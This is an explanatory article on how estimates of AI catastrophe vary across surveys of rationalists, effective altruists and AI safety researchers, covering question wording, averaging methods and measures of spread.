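# How widely estimates of AI catastrophe vary among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers

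## The communities, their estimates and the surveys

An estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability, usually a percentage, that a person gives for artificial intelligence (AI) causing a disaster for humanity as a whole. The disaster is most often an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People informally call their estimate "p(doom)", a term with no fixed definition. Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers often make and compare these estimates, and volunteers, think tanks and academics have surveyed these groups since the late 2000s. The answers bear on whether people who try hard to think carefully arrive at similar estimates, and whether those estimates are high.

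### Three overlapping groups

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and related blogs such as Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Its members want to form accurate beliefs and act well on them, and they use tools from probability theory and research on cognitive bias. Some know each other only online. In the 2024 LessWrong census, a survey of the site's users, 35% of respondents said they had been to a LessWrong meetup.

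Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, named in 2011, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. Its donors and workers focus on global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity's long-term survival, including AI.

AI safety is more a field of work than a movement. Its researchers study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and many specialise in alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people intend. They work at AI companies, universities and non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

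One person can belong to all three groups. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 26% of respondents called themselves members of effective altruism and another 31% answered "sorta". For the AI alignment community, the figures were 24% and 29%. Even for LessWrong itself, only 45% called themselves members without qualification.

About 13% of respondents to the 2025 ACX survey called themselves rationalists or "Less Wrongers", and 12% called themselves effective altruists. These shares are small, but the 13% amounts to 700 people, more than twice the number who took the whole 2024 LessWrong census. Some people also take more than one of these surveys. According to *2022 Survey Results*, an analysis of that year's LessWrong census, 48% of respondents had taken the ACX survey too.

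The organisers also overlap. *The LessWrong Community Census* recounts that Alexander started the census. Its current organiser, who writes as Screwtape, also coordinates meetups for ACX readers. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a summit for AI safety leaders, and attendees gave their estimates in a survey before the 2026 meeting. LessWrong was once the main way people discovered effective altruism. In 2014, 39% of respondents to the EA Survey had first heard of the movement there, but that share has since dropped below 10%. Agreement among the three groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

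### What it means to give a probability

An estimate of a 20% chance of existential catastrophe is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly one person expects the event. Nobody can calculate it by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because an existential catastrophe happens once or never. Someone who answers 20% finds the catastrophe as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn that holds 20 red balls and 80 white ones. For everyday events, a bet can also express the belief, since a person with a 20% belief should regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Bets work badly for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

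Degrees of belief differ from person to person, but each person's probabilities must be consistent. The probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, so a respondent who puts extinction caused by AI at 30% can't consistently put extinction from all causes at 20%.

Screwtape used the 2024 census to test the rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Half the respondents gave separate probabilities for tariffs under President Trump and for cuts by DOGE, his administration's cost-cutting office. The other half gave one probability for both happening. The averages were 36% for the tariffs, 23% for the cuts and 26% for both. The average for both was three points higher than for the cuts alone, which breaks the rule, but with about a hundred people in each group the gap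 may well be chance.

Estimates can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so forecasters also check calibration. If a person is well calibrated, about a fifth of the things they give a 20% chance turn out to be true. The same census asked respondents to guess the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo, and then to give the probability that their guess was within 10% of the right figure. On average they gave themselves a 20% chance, but none of them came that close. This is weak evidence about how well calibrated rationalists are, because everyone can get a single obscure question wrong in the same way. A fair test would need many questions.

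No such test exists for existential catastrophe. An estimator's record on other questions may be informative, but no one has a record on this one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the potential dangers of AI, notes that there is also no standard method for calculating p(doom). Each estimate depends on the estimator's views about when powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Two people who both answer 20% may disagree on all three. For example, one may expect powerful AI soon and think it mostly controllable, while the other expects it late and thinks control nearly hopeless.

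Rationalists put numbers on such risks because words such as "possible" or "a real risk" can hide a large disagreement, such as one between 2% and 40%. A person who has written down a number can also revise it when new evidence comes in. Rationalists estimate probabilities for many other questions too. The 2024 census collected them for the existence of God, intelligent aliens and our living in a computer simulation, as well as for a global catastrophe.

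Effective altruists have a more practical reason to estimate the risk, because they must choose between causes. Suppose a project would remove one hundredth of the extinction risk from AI. If the risk is 10%, the project lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 8 million deaths in expectation with eight billion people alive. If the risk is 0.1%, the same project prevents 80,000. That could still be an excellent use of money, but it might no longer beat the alternatives.

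### Why the answer matters

Campaigners and policy writers sometimes cite expert agreement as evidence that the risk is high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, appeals to a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20%. It also cites a survey from that year in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

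By the same figure, 62% of those researchers put the chance below 10%. This does not refute the proposal, because a person who believes in a 3% chance of human extinction can consistently call it a significant threat and want a treaty. People can therefore agree on taking the risk seriously without agreeing on its size.

Disagreement, by contrast, can suggest that the numbers mean little. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that they depend on whom you ask. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, has put them at 99% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that asked 241 language models for estimates, notes that human estimates vary widely and that AI researchers in one large survey gave answers from 0% to 100%.

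This argument could affect which risks get attention and money. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complain that effective altruists' concern with speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

The survey's 1,321 answers to that question ranged from 0% to 100%. Two respondents, one at each end, are enough to produce that range, so it doesn't show how closely the other 1,319 agree. Measuring that requires summaries that include every answer.

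### Mean, median, quartiles and standard deviation

Suppose nine people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 95%.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which here is 225 divided by 9, or 25%. The median is the middle answer, the fifth of the nine, which is 10%. A newspaper could truthfully report either as the average. Six of the nine people gave an answer below the mean, because the answers of 95% and 50% raise it.

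The quartiles divide the ordered answers into quarters, and the second quartile is the median. In this set, the first quartile is the third answer, 5%, and the third quartile is the seventh, 30%. The middle half of the answers therefore runs from 5% to 30%, an interval called the interquartile range.

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, one squares each answer's distance from the mean of 25%, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of answers and takes the square root. For the nine answers, the squares add up to 7,442. Dividing by 8 gives 930.25, and the square root is 30.5 percentage points, which is more than the mean. Since no probability lies below zero, the result can't be read as "25%, give or take 30.5". A standard deviation this large relative to the mean suggests a lopsided set, with many low answers and a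 few very high ones.

If the most worried person lowers their estimate from 95% to 50%, the mean falls to 20% and the standard deviation to about 19 points. The median and both quartiles stay the same. So a few extreme respondents can greatly change the mean and standard deviation while barely changing the median.

One respondent to the Tokyo question guessed 25 billion stations, which raised the mean guess from 729 to about 103 million. The median was 200 with or without that answer, and the true number was 882. Probabilities stop at 100%, so a single answer can't distort the mean as much in a survey of AI risk, but in a poll of a few dozen people, a handful of answers above 90% can still raise it considerably.

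### The main surveys

The longest series is the LessWrong census, with eleven editions from 2009 to 2024. The think tank Rethink Priorities runs a survey of effective altruists, and its *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports how the 2024 respondents ranked causes. Also in 2024, the technology company AE Studio surveyed both effective altruists and alignment researchers. The ACX survey has the most participants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 of them but presents no results on AI risk.

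Polls of people who work on AI risk are much smaller. Rob Bensinger of MIRI published *Existential risk from AI survey results* in 2021. The newest poll, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), covers attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all human work.

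Two further surveys include people outside the three groups, for comparison. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts polled authors from leading AI conferences and journals, most of whom do not work on safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

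| Year | Survey | Population | Respondents | What the organisers asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2024 | LessWrong census | Users of LessWrong and related sites | 61 to 3,083 per edition; 279 in 2024 | Background and opinions; in 2024 also the probability of a global catastrophe |
| 2021 | *Existential risk from AI survey results* | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 | Two probabilities that failures connected with AI drastically reduce the value of the future |
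| 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Authors in leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this question | Probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| 2024 | EA Survey | Effective altruists | 2,078, of whom about 1,850 rated causes | How much of the available resources each cause should receive |
| 2024 | AE Studio surveys | Alignment researchers and effective altruists | About 375 in total | Demographics, personality and views on EA and alignment |
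| 2025 | ACX survey | Readers of Astral Codex Ten | 5,975 | Politics, health, habits and community membership |
| 2026 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | 59 | Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100; expected year of AGI |
| 2026 | Kestin and Soares | Audience of a public event at Harvard | 89 who answered both before and after | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes on unimpeded |

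The questions differ too much between surveys to compare the answers directly, and respondents are seldom a random sample of their group. Turnout also varies widely. The LessWrong census had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 558 in 2023 and half that number in 2024. Screwtape ran another edition that closed in January 2026, but LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of such polls with entries up to February 2026, lists no results for it.

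The table excludes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it had participants try to change one another's minds as well as surveying them. The participants were specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within a few years).

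## What the surveys mean by catastrophe

Someone who answers 20% in one of these surveys may be thinking of everyone dying, of people living on without control over their future, or of a pleasant future that falls far short of what it could have been. The surveys differ in which outcomes they cover, whether AI must be the cause, how far ahead respondents should look, what respondents should assume and how they should enter a number.

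### The exact questions

In the 2024 LessWrong census, Screwtape asked for the probability of "a global catastrophe that wipes out 90% or more of humanity before 2100". The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports a poll that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, which received 75 replies. They asked how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was at any point in time. They defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". They counted a catastrophe as due to AI if different choices about developing, deploying or governing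 AI could have prevented it.

In 2021, Bensinger asked two questions about the chance that the future's overall value "will be drastically less than it could have been". The first was about this happening because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second was about it happening because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

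| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2024 | Death of at least 90% of humanity | Any | 2100 |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Avoidable mistakes in developing, deploying or governing AI | None |
| Bensinger, first question, 2021 | A future drastically less valuable than it could have been | Too little technical AI safety research | None |
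| Bensinger, second question, 2021 | The same | AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended | None |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 |

The census wording is recent. In older editions, the question's title referred to a global catastrophic risk, but respondents were asked for the probability of reaching 2100 without one, so someone who put the risk at 10% might have entered 10 or 90. Screwtape's first rewording contained two negations, and he replaced it when a reader asked for a version with none. He was reluctant to do so because each change makes the answers harder to compare with earlier years.

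### Which outcomes count

A group's estimate can differ severalfold depending on which outcome a survey asks about. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and separately the chance of extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The experts' median was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but six times as high for extinction, so the choice of outcome also affects how much the two groups seem to disagree.

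A "drastically" less valuable future is harder to define than extinction or a death toll of 90%. Bensinger told a reader who asked about this that he meant a large relative loss, and that losing 10% of the future's potential value would qualify. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition requires a much larger loss, with most of humanity's potential gone and very little left. A future with 60% of the possible value would be an existential catastrophe under Bensinger's definition but not Ord's.

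Bensinger expected the threshold to matter little because he thought AI failures would almost always destroy at least 98% of the future's value. That holds for respondents who agree with him about failure, but the threshold could largely determine the answers of those who expect a mediocre future.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has used a stricter definition elsewhere. One of its researchers, Jhrosenberg, quotes the part on "unrecoverable collapse" in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. It requires the world economy to stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. If AI systems permanently took control but left billions of people alive in a working economy, this would not count as unrecoverable collapse, though it would count as permanent disempowerment in the 2026 survey.

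### Cause, deadline and condition

Neither the 2024 census question nor the 2026 question names AI as the cause, so respondents should count all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where most attendees specialised in dangers other than AI, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19% from all causes and 5% from AI. The gap is probably smaller among AI safety leaders, but it can't be calculated from the 2026 answers. One attendee thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

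An early edition of the census asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity. The answers show which disaster respondents considered most likely, but not how probable they thought it was.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about catastrophes caused by AI but defined these very broadly. They included wars that AI makes worse, deliberate misuse of AI, and cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader pointed out that a nuclear war in 2050 would count if a well-designed AI could have prevented it and nobody had built one. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. An answer to their question can therefore combine the risk of harm from AI with the risk of failing to build AI that would have prevented harm.

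Bensinger's second question is narrower, because it leaves out disasters in which an AI does exactly what its users want. His first question leaves out failures that even a huge research effort would not have prevented.

A longer deadline can only raise a consistent person's estimate or leave it unchanged. In the 2020 poll, the median was 10% with no deadline and 5% for the next fifty years. The deadline most affects the answers of people who expect powerful AI late. Someone who expects it around 2150 can put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at almost 0% and still think AI will probably destroy humanity eventually.

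None of the five questions in the table tells respondents to assume that advanced AI arrives. If a catastrophe requires advanced AI, the answer is a product of two beliefs:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI)

A person who thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, should put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One of Bensinger's respondents answered about 2% to both questions and explained that doubts about AGI were not the reason for the low answers, since they thought humans were about 94% likely to achieve it. Assuming that AGI is achieved would raise that person's estimate only from 2% to about 2.1%.

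Kestin and Soares set a stronger condition in their survey at a Harvard event by asking respondents to suppose that AI development continues unimpeded. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers who had answered a similar question without that condition. They list the condition as one likely reason for the difference, along with the self-selected audience, the different answer format and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

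Some percentages in the 2020 poll are easy to misquote because they are conditional. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked respondents to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and estimate the probability of each of five explanations, such as war or a single hostile AI system. The medians were between 10% and 12.5%. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe through war is the figure for war multiplied by the probability of any AI catastrophe. If both are 10%, the result is 1%.

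### Typed numbers and ready-made options

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to choose from a list of 33 probabilities, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Bensinger let respondents type any number. The median answer to his second question was 30%, compared with 10% in the 2020 poll, even though the 2020 definition covered more kinds of catastrophe.

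Bensinger argued that the many fine steps at the low end of the list made low answers look normal. The list also put the smallest numbers first, and he had to scroll down three pages to find 65%, though he doubted that the order mattered much. The list does lean low in that its middle option is 20%, so a respondent without a firm view who chose the middle option would answer 20%.

The fine steps may be justified, however, because a person who believes the risk is 0.01% needs an option close to that figure, while a person who believes it is 93% can choose 95% with little loss of accuracy.

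A member of the 2020 team suggested other reasons for the gap, including chance and the different questions. They also pointed to MIRI, whose staff gave much higher estimates than others. About 19% of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked there, compared with 2% in the 2020 poll. MIRI staff can't explain the whole gap, because the median on Bensinger's second question was still 26% without them and those who named no employer. The two polls also reached different organisations, so measuring the effect of the format would take an experiment in which similar people used each one.

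*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who gave the far lower estimates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

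This raises the possibility that people who type 5% mean something far smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, considers this unlikely. She argues that someone who thought the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also knows of only one study that found the effect. And AI researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who had not. Her argument makes it hard to dismiss every 5% as a rounding error, but it doesn't settle which format best captures what people believe.

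Some respondents also type probabilities in the wrong format. The census instructions define 0.5 as half a percent, but four of 261 respondents in 2024 entered 0.5 as the chance that a fair coin lands heads.

### One set of beliefs, several answers

Suppose a survey respondent named Maya imagines 100 equally likely futures. Nothing terrible happens in 66 of them. The table sorts the other 34 and shows which count as a catastrophe under four of the survey questions.

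| Maya's futures | Number | Census, 2024 | Summit, 2026 | Bensinger's second question, 2021 | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone before 2100, against its deployers' intentions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AI takes control for good before 2100; people survive, but most of the future's value is lost | 8 | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| AI kills everyone or takes control after 2100, with the same loss | 6 | – | – | 6 | 6 |
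| AI obeys, but people use it so badly that most of the future's value is lost | 10 | – | – | – | 10 |
| A pandemic kills 95% of humanity before 2100; the survivors recover | 5 | 5 | – | – | – |
| A pandemic unrelated to AI kills everyone before 2100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| **Maya's answer** | | **10%** | **13%** | **18%** | **28%** |

In the 2020 poll she would have to choose 30%, the option nearest 28%. Her answer to Bensinger's first question depends on how many of the 18 AI failures a huge research effort would have prevented. If the effort would have prevented 12, she answers 12%.

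Now suppose that AI development continues unimpeded in 50 of her 100 futures, and that these 50 include 15 of the 18 in which AI kills everyone or takes control. Her answer to Kestin and Soares would be 15 out of 50, or 30%. But if a journalist asked her for the chance that AI kills everyone before 2100, she would say 4%, based on the same beliefs.

Some people's answers change more than others' from one question to another. A person who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone within decades gives almost the same high number to every question. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 98% to the first question and 96% to the second. Another answered 20% and 90%, because they thought enough technical research was necessary to avoid disaster but far from sufficient.

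### A randomised test

Two surveys may disagree because their wording differs or because different people answered. AI Impacts separated these effects in its 2023 survey of published AI researchers by assigning three versions of a question at random. In each version, respondents gave the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the deadline differed.

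| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

Both the median and the mean answers were higher for loss of control than for AI advances in general. They should not be, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause the disaster. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a gap that arises by chance), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round showed the same pattern. Perhaps naming a specific way for things to go wrong makes the disaster easier to imagine.

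Even so, wording explains very little of the spread in these answers. Based on the published means and standard deviations, differences between the three versions account for about 0.6% of the variance across all 2,637 answers. The rest comes from differences between people who answered the same version.

Because all three versions describe the same outcome, the test can't show how people would answer if the organisers asked about extinction alone. Grace acknowledges that it's unclear how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction, and some of them mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

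Responses to another question, which nearly all respondents answered, hint that a question's format and the outcome it describes can affect estimates more than small changes to the cause. Respondents had to assume the existence of AI that can outperform humans at every task and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9%, and the median was 5%. Assuming such powerful AI should, if anything, raise the estimates. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the high answers, although the different description of the outcome could also have contributed.

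These medians date from 2023, so they are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what AI researchers think now. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but Grace still described the results as "coming soon" when the organization posted its FAQ in October 2025.

### Different readings of the same words

At the 2026 summit everyone answered the same question, and the answers ran from 5% to 95%. Wording can explain part of such a range only if people understand the words differently. The attendees' comments show that they did:

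- One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.
- Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences kept a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed.
- A third counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. Deliberately handing power to a successor species that kept many human values didn't qualify.
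- A fourth found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most people have over their lives even today.

If AI systems ran everything and human values flourished, the first attendee might count that as disempowerment, while the second would not. Their answers could differ by 40 percentage points if both thought this future 40% likely and agreed about everything else.

Some of Bensinger's respondents estimated how much their answers depended on their reading of the question. One answered 50% to his second question but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if taking the words literally, and a third answered 96% but would have said about 85% on a different interpretation of the deployers' intentions. These shifts of 11 to 35 points are large, given that the middle half of the summit answers ran from 14% to 50%. But people who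 found the question ambiguous were probably more likely to comment, so the typical shift may be much smaller.

Respondents may interpret a term differently even when a survey defines it. A member of the team behind the 2020 poll suspected that some respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the poll defined it more broadly. Some respondents may also report the estimate their own arguments lead to, while others adjust theirs towards other people's views.

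The most extreme answers in Bensinger's survey reflect a disagreement about what AGI would do to humanity, not just different readings of the questions. One respondent, who answered 98% and 96%, expected "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips". Another answered about 2% to both questions despite thinking AGI almost certain to arrive.

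## How to measure the spread, and what would count as convergence

Even when everyone reads a question the same way, judging whether their answers are close requires a standard of comparison. Finding one is fairly easy for probabilities, because every answer must be between 0% and 100%.

### Yardsticks for answers between 0% and 100%

If respondents picked their answers at random, with every number from 0% to 100% equally likely, the quartiles would be about 25% and 75%, so the interquartile range would be about 50 points. The standard deviation would be about 29 points (100 divided by the square root of 12). A survey with this much spread shows no more agreement than random answers would.

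The standard deviation can't exceed 50 points. It reaches that limit when half the respondents answer 0% and the other half 100%.

| Answers | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same answer | 0 points | 0 points |
| Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 29 points | 50 points |
| Half answer 0%, half answer 100% | 50 points | 100 points |
| 95 people answer 0%, five answer 100% | 22 points | 0 points |

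Both measures can mislead, as in the last row, where five respondents disagree as much as possible with the other 95. The interquartile range is still zero, because everyone in the middle half answered 0%, and the standard deviation is lower than for random answers.

The standard deviation is low because the mean is low. If the mean answer is m%, the standard deviation can be at most √(m × (100 − m)) percentage points. That limit is about 22 for a mean of 5% and 30 for a mean of 10%, and it peaks at 50 for a mean of 50%. A group with low estimates will therefore tend to have a fairly small standard deviation however much its members disagree.

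### Percentage points and odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11, and a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.01. The odds ratio is the larger odds divided by the smaller, which here is 11.

Suppose Ann puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bill puts it at 10%, while Carla says 40% and Dev says 49%. Both pairs are nine percentage points apart, but Ann and Bill are much further apart when measured by the ratio of their odds. Bill's odds are 11 times Ann's, while Dev's are about 1.4 times Carla's.

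| Estimates | Gap in points | Odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% (Ann and Bill) | 9 | 0.010 and 0.11 | 11 |
| 40% and 49% (Carla and Dev) | 9 | 0.67 and 0.96 | 1.4 |
| 90% and 99% | 9 | 9 and 99 | 11 |

The odds ratio measures how much evidence it would take to bring one person to the other's view. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Ann would need evidence that multiplies her odds by 11 to reach Bill's 10%. The same evidence would take Bill to 55%. Carla would need evidence that multiplies her odds by only 1.4 to reach Dev's 49%.

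For some decisions the gap in points matters more. With eight billion people alive, a nine-point difference in extinction risk amounts to 720 million expected deaths for either pair. For someone choosing between causes, though, the ratio matters more. A project that removes a fixed share of the risk does a tenth as much good by Ann's estimate as by Bill's, but about four fifths as much by Carla's as by Dev's.

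The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between two groups. If the middle half of one group's answers runs from 1% to 10% and another's from 20% to 60%, the first group has a much smaller spread in percentage points (9 compared with 40). But its spread is larger in odds, because the odds at its upper quartile are 11 times those at its lower quartile, compared with 6 times for the second group.

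Odds have drawbacks too. Answers of 0% and 100% have odds of zero and infinity, so neither gives a usable ratio. Odds also magnify differences that people may not be able to judge. Measured as a ratio of odds, the gap between 0.1% and 0.01% is as large as the gap between 10% and 1.1%, though few respondents could explain why they chose one tiny number over the other.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

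Between-person spread is how far apart different people's estimates are, while within-person uncertainty is how unsure one person is of their own estimate. People easily confuse the two, as one reader did in the comments on the 2026 summit survey.

The middle half of the attendees had given a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The reader thought the survey understated the uncertainty, and pointed to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Another reader replied that this range described one person's beliefs, while the survey reported many people's medians. The first reader agreed, and compared the attendees' medians with those of published AI researchers instead.

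All 59 attendees could have had a range as wide as Kokotajlo's and still have named medians within a few years of one another, agreeing closely on a date that none of them felt sure about. Conversely, people can disagree widely without being unsure, as when half a group is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and the other half is certain of 2060.

With a yes-or-no event such as extinction, within-person uncertainty is harder to see because a single probability includes it. Suppose one respondent thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk of extinction, or hard, with a 99% risk. They answer 50%, the average of the two. Another respondent also answers 50%, but because they think survival depends on luck that nobody can foresee. A survey would record perfect agreement, even though the first respondent expects to change their answer to 1% or 99% once they learn how hard alignment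 is, and the second doesn't expect to change theirs.

Most surveys of AI risk ask for one number per person, so they measure between-person spread and reveal little about within-person uncertainty.

### Three ways to average the same answers

The mean and the median are the most common summaries. Forecasters also use the geometric mean of odds. They convert each of n people's answers into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability.

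The table starts with the nine invented answers used earlier (1%, 4%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 95%) and alters one answer at a time to show which changes affect each average.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original nine | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| Lowest answer is 0.0001% instead of 1% | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Highest answer is 50% instead of 95% | 20% | 10% | 13% |
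| Highest answer is 99.99% instead of 95% | 26% | 10% | 29% |

Changing one of nine answers from 1% to one in a million barely changes the mean, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than half. The average should reflect the lower answer if the person has strong evidence for it. But if they typed a lot of zeros just to mean "very unlikely", one careless answer has too much influence on the result.

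The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean. When one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one of the experts is right and you can't tell which, 5.5% is the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds can also produce inconsistent results. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%, while the mean gives each a third.

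Neither average is right when experts hold independent evidence. In another example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50% on a claim, find separate evidence against it and each end up at 25%. Someone who combines their evidence should go down to 10%, below both estimates. Rationalists and AI safety researchers read many of the same arguments, so this would rarely apply to them.

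Defenders of the geometric mean of odds mainly cite its track record. A commenter on the essay reported that this method and the median both far outperform the mean on the forecasting questions he cares about. Those questions have known outcomes, so the record may not carry over to estimates of extinction risk.

### Bates's synthetic forecasts

The choice of average was central to a dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, in which Alex Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, assuming that AGI is invented. Bates had surveyed 42 people from rationalist and effective altruist sites, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. When asked directly for the overall probability, all 42 respondents averaged a much higher 23.2%.

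They also estimated the probability of six steps towards catastrophe, which Bates adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each estimate assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened. The averages below are geometric means of odds.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
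| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. Bates argued that this hides how much people disagree about each step, and borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when estimates suggest there should be many. Bates generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step separately and multiplying the six answers.

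About half of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts came out below 3%, because one low answer is enough to make the whole product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, even if the sixth step is at 100%. Around 5% of the forecasts were at 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. Bates put less weight on that figure than on the shape of the distribution, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

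The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

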